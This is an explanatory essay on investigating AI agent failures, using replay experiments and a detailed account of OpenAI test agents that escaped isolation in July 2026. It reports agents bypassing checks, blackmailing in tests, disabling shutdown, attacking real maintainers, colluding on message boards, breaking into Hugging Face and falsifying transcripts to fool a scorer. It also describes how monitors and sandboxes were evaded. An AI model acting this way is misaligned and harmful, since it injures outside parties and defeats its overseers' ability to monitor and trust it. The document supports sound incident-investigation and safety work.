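Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. With both steps redone, the failure rate is 9%. Restoring the first step's original error raises it to 30%, a contribution of 21 points. If the second step's error has already been restored, restoring the first raises the rate from 30% to 100%, a contribution of 70 points. The average is 45.5 points, or 0.455, and the second step has the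 same average. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no effect.

These are good results, but on small artificial examples in which Shah had planted the answer. They don't show how well the method works on a real agent, and Shah leaves live tools out of scope. The method also takes many runs, since 100 from each of 60 steps is 6,000. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests something like a binary search, in which the investigator tests the middle of the transcript, then keeps testing the middle of whichever half contains the change. That would take about 6 tests instead of 60.

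The alternative is to have another model read the transcript and name the step that caused the failure. When researchers introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task in 2025, the best method named the right step only about 14% of the time. Later scores are hard to interpret because *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. A successor, Who&When Pro, avoids disputed human labels by replaying runs and inserting one known error into each, which produced 12,326 labelled cases.

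Canale and Soulis drop the labels. In their benchmark, a model reads a failed run from the simulated back office of an online retailer, then names a step and one replacement action. The program restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. The score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate when the agent's own action goes through the same procedure. Subtracting the second rate removes the successes the agent would have had on a second try.

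On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points with a single action. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. When the researchers forced a strong model to act at the last step, a shortcut that works on older benchmarks, its score fell by 17.1 points.

A repair can succeed without revealing why the failure happened, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. At the shop, replacing the address change with a question to the account holder would fix the failure whether the cause was a misreading, an injection or a stale note. To find the cause, an investigator still has to vary the suspected input.

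Closed environments seem to help models find the faulty step. *ReplayRCA* gives its agents a small set of typed tools and an environment that the researchers can restore exactly, and before each intervention the program confirms that every earlier result comes out the same. Canale and Soulis also report that in another benchmark, TraceElephant, complete records and reproducible environments made it easier to attribute failures correctly. That supports hard limits indirectly, because an environment is much easier to reproduce when little can get in or out of it.

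### Mistake or misalignment

Suppose the replays have shown that the request about open orders made the agent change the address. The investigator still doesn't know why the model complied. It may have taken "all open orders" to include the other customer's. Or it may have recognized that the sender had no right to change that order, and changed it anyway because that was the quickest way to close the conversation. The agent would use the same permitted tool in the same way in either case, so the investigator can't tell which happened by restricting its tools.

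*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the study of why a model acted as it did model forensics. The essay classes a harmful action as misalignment if the AI system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. It treats a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, without assuming that models have human-like motives.

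The right fix depends on why the model acted. The essay gives a hypothetical example of a model that deletes code meant to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs something stronger and more expensive.

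The essay collects ten alarming cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. Two of them show how replay with one change can test a motive:

- **Blackmail.** In a test where Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, it blackmailed a person in 86% of runs. The prompt included an instruction to analyse what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.
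- **Shutdown.** Models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though they had instructions not to. This looked like self-preservation, but the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When researchers said that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared.

The shutdown case is more convincing than the blackmail case because clearing up the conflict removed the behaviour completely. In the blackmail case, the instruction explains most of the rate, but the remaining 18% is still high. The drop also doesn't show that the model failed to realise blackmail was wrong, because a prompt can push a model towards something it would call wrong if asked. The essay cites a separate experiment that gives better evidence against self-preservation as the motive. In that experiment, sentences of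 self-preservation reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate.

These ten cases show that a harmful action by itself is weak evidence of motive. They were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate the odds that the next alarming case is innocent.

### A model that avoided the work

The essay's most detailed case is about laziness. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, to add a type checker to a software library. A type checker finds places where code uses the wrong kind of data, and this one was supposed to run before every commit (a saved change to the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the checker blocked the model's commit. The model could fix them all or bypass the check, which would violate its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often included remarks about how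 much work the fixes would be.

The researchers tested the laziness explanation by working out what else should be true:

1. **Fewer errors.** A model that avoids work should take the shortcut less often when there is less work. As the researchers reduced the number of errors, the workaround rate fell smoothly.
2. **A third-person question.** A model that had misunderstood the task should sometimes say that a developer in this position needn't fix the errors. Kimi never did.
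3. **A chance to hide it.** The researchers let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. A model trying to conceal the shortcut should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly. Kimi didn't.

The essay concludes that the laziness was real but that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. That seems slightly generous to the model. The essay's definition of misalignment requires only that the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and the second test suggests that Kimi could tell what the user wanted. The third test can support a finding of misalignment more easily than it can rule one out, because a model that knowingly cuts a corner may not bother to hide it. The essay acknowledges that the third test could have missed misalignment if the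 model suspected a test, found the choice confusing, or was willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

The method is still good, because each test could have come out the other way and the smooth fall in the first is hard to explain by a misunderstanding. The shop could similarly vary how much effort the correct action takes. If the agent changes the wrong order more often when checking an order's owner takes ten lookups instead of one, effort is part of the explanation.

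### Replaying an attack on real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate its own tests in 2026. In a cybersecurity exercise in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet and submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 runs. (This was separate from the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face in the same month.)

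In its reasoning, the model had described the people it attacked as simulated. If it sincerely believed this, the attack was a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether it did by replaying the end of the run. The attack had relied on internet access, which also made an exact replay impossible, so a separate program generated realistic tool results based on the original transcript. Each replay began just before the model submitted its code and gave it a summary of its earlier work. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly whether the attack was acceptable.

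With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking, and with 16 pieces it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

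The extra evidence changed the model's answers but not its actions, so a simple lack of information can't explain the behaviour. But the behaviour isn't clearly misalignment either, because the question of real harm may never have come up during the task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real harm. The definition of misalignment requires a single answer to what the system knew, and here the answer depended on whether the model was asked.

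Järviniemi and colleagues think the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", in which the model finds bad arguments for carrying on. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had been honestly confused, it should also have made some errors in the other direction.

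### How far to trust the reasoning text

Replay can test an explanation, but investigators have to think of the explanation first, and they mostly get their ideas from the model's chain of thought. For example, Kimi's remarks about the amount of work led the researchers to suspect laziness. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says that model forensics depends critically on the chain of thought. Even a tool that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour wouldn't replace it, because investigators would still need to know what to ask.

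Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that this would miss some cases and that the opportunity might be fragile. The outlook was fairly good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, which makes it harder for them to hide anything. By November, however, another OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), concluded that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they scale.

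AISI reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of new models. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), found that some properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to.

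Investigators can therefore infer less than they used to from what the reasoning text leaves out. If the support agent's reasoning never mentions that the order belongs to somebody else, the model may still have taken it into account. Choosing which order to update is far easier than a 40-minute maths problem, so the model could do it without writing anything down. The text is probably most informative about long, difficult tasks, because AISI found that models still struggled to keep content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words.

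There are reasons not to give up on it. AISI measured what models could do when instructed to leave things out, which doesn't show how often they do so unprompted. OpenAI reported that agents built on GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with records of their own runs, but that their reasoning remained open about it. Relying on actions alone has problems too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. (Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, which this figure leaves out.)

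It makes sense to treat a chain of thought as a list of possible causes to test. If the agent's reasoning says "the customer asked for all open orders", the investigator can delete that sentence, let the model continue from there and see whether the failure rate falls. If it doesn't, the sentence may not have affected the action, or the model may have reached the same conclusion again from the customer's message. Removing both the sentence and the message would help to distinguish these explanations.

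### When the model takes the replay for a test

A replay is a kind of test, and models increasingly notice tests. In one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Anthropic audited signals inside the model and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, this awareness changes behaviour.

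Recognising that a replay is a simulation probably does change how a model acts. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the same replays. They think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more suspicion that it was in an alignment test, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

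A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a study of Gemini models that recognised which bad action a test was looking for and deliberately took it. A model can also mistake a live task for a test, as Mythos 5 did in the AISI incident when it treated real people as part of an exercise. An investigator therefore shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the model wrote that none of it was real.

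Test awareness can make a real cause look harmless. Suppose the support agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a replay. It then changes the wrong order in 0 of 100 replays with the message and 0 of 100 without it, and the investigator wrongly concludes that the message didn't cause the error. The investigator can detect this problem by checking the unedited replays against similar live conversations. If the agent gets 20 of 100 live conversations wrong but none of the unedited replays, something about the replay is changing its behaviour, and the investigator can't trust the comparison between replays with and without the message until they find out what.

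A model may act differently in a replay because it suspects a test, because some state is missing, or because the model version has changed. Hard limits on the agent's capabilities make these causes easier to tell apart. An agent that works only with a copyable database and a few typed tools can run on the same software in the replay as it did live, so the model has fewer clues that it is in a replay. When tool results are simulated, as in AISI's replays, an odd reply from a courier's website might be enough for the model to notice.

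## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. The researchers had few of the advantages that hard limits give an investigator, because the agents had reached services nobody meant them to reach and falsified some of their own records, and the main model could not be run again.

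### The limits that failed

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent attacks a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieves a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Containment therefore depended on hard limits:

- **No open internet.** The agents' machines had no direct connection to it.
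- **No contact between agents.** Each agent worked on its own task in its own sandbox.
- **Package downloads only.** Agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI hosted for this purpose.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". The agents got past all three limits, partly by exploiting previously unknown flaws and partly by using permitted services in unintended ways.

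Artifactory was a weak point in all three limits because it had its own internet connection and all the agents used the same copy. Each agent had permission only to fetch packages, but its authority included anything it could get Artifactory to do. Drawing the arrows beforehand would have shown a possible path from every agent to the internet and to every other agent.

OpenAI wanted the network limits partly for diagnosis. Its technical report on the incident lists "insufficient attribution or visibility into a model's network actions" among the risks its network controls were meant to address.

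### From the first alert to the diagnosis

OpenAI noticed parts of the problem several times before it understood the whole.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
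| 5 July | Artifactory had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | They took it offline, preserved its storage, removed a shared credential and set up a clean copy |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken into its systems | The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
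| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by Artifactory's accounts | Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared records |

On 5 July, responders closed the route they had found. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Nuclear investigators who find one faulty valve also suspect its twin. Similar caution here would have meant suspecting everything else that depended on Artifactory.

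OpenAI's question to Hugging Face on 17 July made sense if the isolation was working, because OpenAI's agents couldn't then have been the attackers. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone suspected the agents at that point, but responders had known for twelve days that agents could take over the component meant to contain them.

The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find the connection, or Hugging Face might have found it first.

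The companies made the link by matching three details. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its own investigation had found the same outside storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The hostname identified OpenAI directly. The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too.

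### A shared credential and separate teams

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. This probably made it harder to tell which agent had done what, as the shared key did at the shop, though OpenAI doesn't say that it slowed the investigation.

The responders on 27 June could still trace the scanning to one evaluation. That was enough to decide whether to stop it, but a single evaluation can contain thousands of agents.

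Removing the shared credential didn't solve the attribution problem, because the agent that started the new message board posted without logging in. Agents put made-up names on their messages, and nothing stopped one from using another's name. On 13 July, 19 of them published cryptographic keys and began signing their messages, which gave them better attribution than the service provided. But they signed only 429 messages that day, so the signatures were little help to investigators.

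The early signs also reached different people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders of the 5 July response did not know that the board existed or understand why contact between agents mattered. They installed a clean copy of Artifactory to repair the break-in, which happened to clear the board as well. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may be why nobody combined the reports.

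OpenAI is less definite about its own responsibility in its technical report than in the blog post published the same day. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says they "should have".

OpenAI also had programs that monitor a model's chain of thought, but they weren't running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident.

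### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the agents' behaviour. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They visited three times and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings on seven agreed questions.

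They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run its models on this material.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

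#### Finding out what was missing

For the first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this selection missed, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the attack activity.

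For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It found them by searching the two models' ExploitGym runs from that week for any mention of the board. This simpler search worked better because nobody had to know in advance what the attack looked like.

The investigators then traced a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for another six. (The categories in METR's table add up to 101, so it may have counted one message twice.) METR concluded that agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This is slightly too strong for a sample of this size, because with one untraced message in 100, the true untraced share could be about 5%. Many transcripts also had gaps, often because an agent's container had reset and lost its recent actions, so METR estimates that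 its transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the activity.

This test was possible because the board was a record separate from the transcripts. The test couldn't measure communication outside the board, and METR found that agents had also exchanged files through external services.

The fuller set corrected some basic misunderstandings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had been handing out much of the work.

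#### Working out the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent learned the real time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240, they would put step 210 at 14:02:30.

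To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was wrong by about nine hours. These tests were easier than the real task because known times tend to occur close together. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within a few minutes.

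Agents had often learned the time through internet access they weren't supposed to have. If that access had been blocked, there would have been far less to reconstruct, but some of these clues would also have been missing.

#### Analysts that the investigators didn't trust

Three people could not read a thousand transcripts of that length in six days, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. METR calls the agents "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

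GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR worried that, as an analyst, it was too charitable to the agents it was reading about. For example, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

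METR did not notice an analyst lying, but isn't confident it would have. It says the work could not have been done in the time available without AI. The most reliable findings are probably those the investigators could check against something else, such as the traced messages and the 20 true times. The counts of motives and intentions depend more on the analysts' judgment.

### Falsified transcripts

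Agents on the board worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one case, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests. METR looked for subtler falsification and found none, but its search also missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. Successful falsification would be hard to detect by design, so 7% is better treated as a minimum.

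The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer. They had worked out the flags within hours of starting the board, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. An investigator listing possible motives in advance would probably not have thought of this one. It is known because the agents wrote about it openly in their reasoning and on the board.

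OpenAI's account of the falsification is hard to reconcile with METR's. In its technical report, OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see, while METR found altered results in transcripts OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may be referring to a different set of logs, but neither document explains the difference.

### What isolation would have answered

Neither METR nor OpenAI compares the seven questions with the failed limits, so the table below is inferred from how the limits were meant to work. In its hypothetical scenario, the same agents look for ways to cheat, but each is confined to its own sandbox, so there is no break-in at Hugging Face to explain.

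| Question | With isolation intact | What the inquiry had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Quick, if OpenAI recorded the model for each run | Trace activity to transcripts, without being able to exclude other models completely |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Quick, because only the task's instructions could reach them | Consider requests and assignments from other agents as well |
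| Did the agents collaborate? | Quick, because they had no way to | Sort over 70,000 messages and files |
| What happened, and in what order? | Fairly quick, because each transcript would be a separate story | Estimate the missing times and combine many transcripts |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Partly, since attempts would still take some finding | Run AI searches that missed some cases |
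| What was their reasoning? | Slow | Read the chains of thought |
| Did the test contribute? | Slow | Compare the tasks and look at how they affected behaviour |

Isolating the agents from each other would have made their reasoning easier to diagnose, because no agent could have influenced another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Without the board, investigators would not have had to consider whether another agent's message led the first to continue.

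But isolation wouldn't have explained why an agent did something it had just described as out of scope. Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway.

The explanation of the agents' motives also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Its investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent could easily have wanted both.

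Replaying the incident might have revealed more about the agents' motives. For example, the investigators could have told the agents that no scorer would read their transcripts, then checked whether they still attacked. But OpenAI had encrypted the main model and blocked even its own researchers from accessing it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators had to infer motives from the transcripts alone.

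OpenAI later found in a related experiment that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran in the program used for its public products, with that program's standing instructions. This suggests that the program and instructions mattered a great deal, but the experiment changed both together, so it doesn't show which made the difference.

There is stronger evidence that the test contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

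### Who set the scope

The obvious objection to the inquiry is that OpenAI had a large say in what it covered. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May, as well as the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that followed. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were out of scope too. So were three questions that METR had previously recommended for such investigations:

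- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had over 100. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

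METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It says these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its findings.

The restrictions matter more for judging OpenAI than for establishing what happened that week. OpenAI provided more data when METR showed that the first selection was inadequate, and METR could check the result itself using the test with 100 messages. Readers can therefore learn a great deal from the inquiry about how the agents behaved, but almost nothing about whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June.

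### The later review of agent activity

After the internet restriction failed, OpenAI could no longer assume that its other agents had stayed inside their sandboxes, so it had to review months of training and evaluation runs. Because some of those runs were allowed to use the web, the reviewers also had to separate permitted visits from forbidden ones.

Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, that OpenAI was still trying to establish the full extent of its agents' activity two months after the first disclosure. On 25 September, OpenAI said that agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. It would not say whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. Without a date, outsiders can't tell whether the leak contradicts OpenAI's August statement that the July incident did not affect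 customer data.

The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two websites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as well as Census Bureau data. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the agents had accessed public information, and that OpenAI found no sign that they had used the commission's credentials or changed its data.

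Outsiders found some of the activity from traces that agents had left on other people's websites. Reuters' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) reported that researchers had already found agents exchanging messages on a German-language wiki. The research lab Transluce found a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. It also found activity aimed at other government agencies, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. A website's records may show what an agent did there without identifying the company running it.

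The security company Asymmetric Security traced agents to 55 websites between March and 20 September. According to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026), most of the data the agents collected was public, but the company also reported signs that agents had erased records of their activity. If they did, a search of the surviving records will miss some of that activity.

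In September, OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 28 July, OpenAI had written that it had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. That may still be true, but its review was far from finished at the time.

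## Designing an agent deployment that can be investigated

Much of the work in the OpenAI inquiry went into recovering facts that a different setup would have recorded, such as when each action happened and which agent wrote each message. A company that is about to deploy an agent can save its future investigators some of that work by planning for an incident in advance:

1. List the questions an investigator would ask.
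2. Choose limits that separate the likeliest causes.
3. Write down what each limit excludes, on what evidence, and until when.
4. Test the limits.
5. Raise an alarm when one fails.
6. Rehearse an investigation.

Companies that run agents already do several of these things, though mostly to prevent harm.

### Choosing limits that separate causes

The incident that worries the shop most is a parcel that goes to a stranger. An investigator would ask:

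- Which account changed the address, and in which conversation?
- Where did the new address come from?
- What had the agent read, and had any check refused it?
- Which limits were working at the time?
- Can the shop run the conversation again?

The shop's original three limits left a misread request and a prompt injection as almost equally likely explanations, at 54% and 45%. More limits on the other causes would hardly help, so the shop needs a limit that affects these two differently.

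The second question suggests one. At present the model copies the new address from a message into the tool call, so either a planted instruction or a mix-up between customers can send a parcel to a stranger. Suppose instead that the logged-in customer types the new address into a form. The address tool accepts only an order number and a form entry number, both of which must belong to that customer. The model still selects which order to change, but it can't write an address.

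The parcel's destination now helps identify the cause. If it went to the customer's new flat instead of their office, the model probably picked the wrong order. If it went to an address the customer doesn't recognize, the model didn't supply that address, no matter what it had read. The investigator should then look for somebody who logged in as the customer or found a way around the tool. A stolen customer login wasn't among the shop's five causes, so the shop should add it. However, customers now have to fill in a form, which is less convenient than asking in a sentence.

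### Limits against harm and limits for diagnosis

Separate credentials make failures easier to trace, though they prevent very few by themselves. Suppose the shop gives its two agents different keys with the same permissions. Both agents can still make the same mistakes, so there are just as many wrong address changes, but the log now shows whose key was used for each one. In the original proportions, the returns agent causes 20% of wrong changes, which can now be traced to it immediately. The other 80% still have four possible causes, assuming that thieves steal the support agent's key. On average, the uncertainty about the cause falls from 2.23 bits to about 1.51.

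If the shop also stops the returns agent's key from changing addresses, and that rule fails 1% of the time, about a fifth of the incidents disappear. The average uncertainty about the remaining incidents rises from 1.51 to 1.88 bits because the rule prevents the ones that were easy to explain. The investigator has no more work than before, since the total uncertainty is about 150 bits for both the original 100 incidents and the remaining 80.

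AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends separate identities partly because incident response is harder when several agents share an account. AWS also wants the separation to stop agents from taking on people's permissions, so separate identities can also reduce harm once their permissions differ.

Some limits reduce harm but make diagnosis harder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs its code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on the user's desktop. The isolation protected the rest of the computer, but it also shut out the monitoring software that companies install on employees' machines. Administrators can now export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

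Cowork's first version also ran the agent itself inside the virtual machine, so Cowork couldn't respond if the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside and kept only the code that the agent runs in the virtual machine. If the machine fails to start now, the agent can help the user work out what went wrong.

### Writing down what each limit excludes

An investigator can use a limit only if they know exactly what it covers. The shop should therefore keep a register that lists, for each limit, the causes it rules out, the similar causes it doesn't rule out, the evidence that it works, and the date or event after which somebody has to check it again.

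People often forget which causes a restriction doesn't rule out. Anthropic explains in its Claude Code documentation that the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, while the agent's file tools and external tool servers still run directly on the user's machine. An investigator therefore can't rule out an edit made with a file tool just because the sandbox was on.

An accurate entry can also mislead an investigator. Cowork's network rules let the agent contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file could contain an attacker's key to that service and instructions to upload the user's other files with it. The files then went through an approved address to the attacker's Anthropic account. An investigator who read "can contact only approved addresses" might have ruled out a leak. Anthropic now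 treats each approved address as permission to do everything possible there, and blocks requests that don't carry the virtual machine's own token.

Willison (2026) complains that the makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. A company that buys a sandbox may have to test it to fill in its register.

The shop's register might look like this:

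| Limit | Main purpose | What it excludes | How the shop checks it | Check again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the address service can change addresses | Diagnosis | A change with no log entry | Compare addresses with the previous day's backup | Somebody adds a database account |
| Each conversation has its own key, valid for one customer's orders | Both | A change to another customer's order | Try it with two dummy customers every hour | The program that issues keys changes |
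| New addresses come only from the customer's form | Both | An address supplied by the model or a planted message | Send the tool a typed address | The address tool changes |
| The customer confirms each change with a code | Harm | No particular cause, since it makes all of them rarer | Enter a wrong code for a dummy order | The code service changes |
| The returns agent's key can't change addresses | Harm | A change by the returns agent | Try it on a dummy order every hour | The returns agent gets a new tool |
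| The database accepts agents' keys only from the shop's server | Harm | A stolen key used from elsewhere | Try to log in from outside every hour | The network changes |
| The agent keeps no notes between conversations | Both | A stale note | Plant an unusual word and look for it in the next conversation | The program gains a memory feature |
| Model and prompt versions are fixed | Diagnosis | An unnoticed update | Read the versions in each log entry | The shop adopts a new version |

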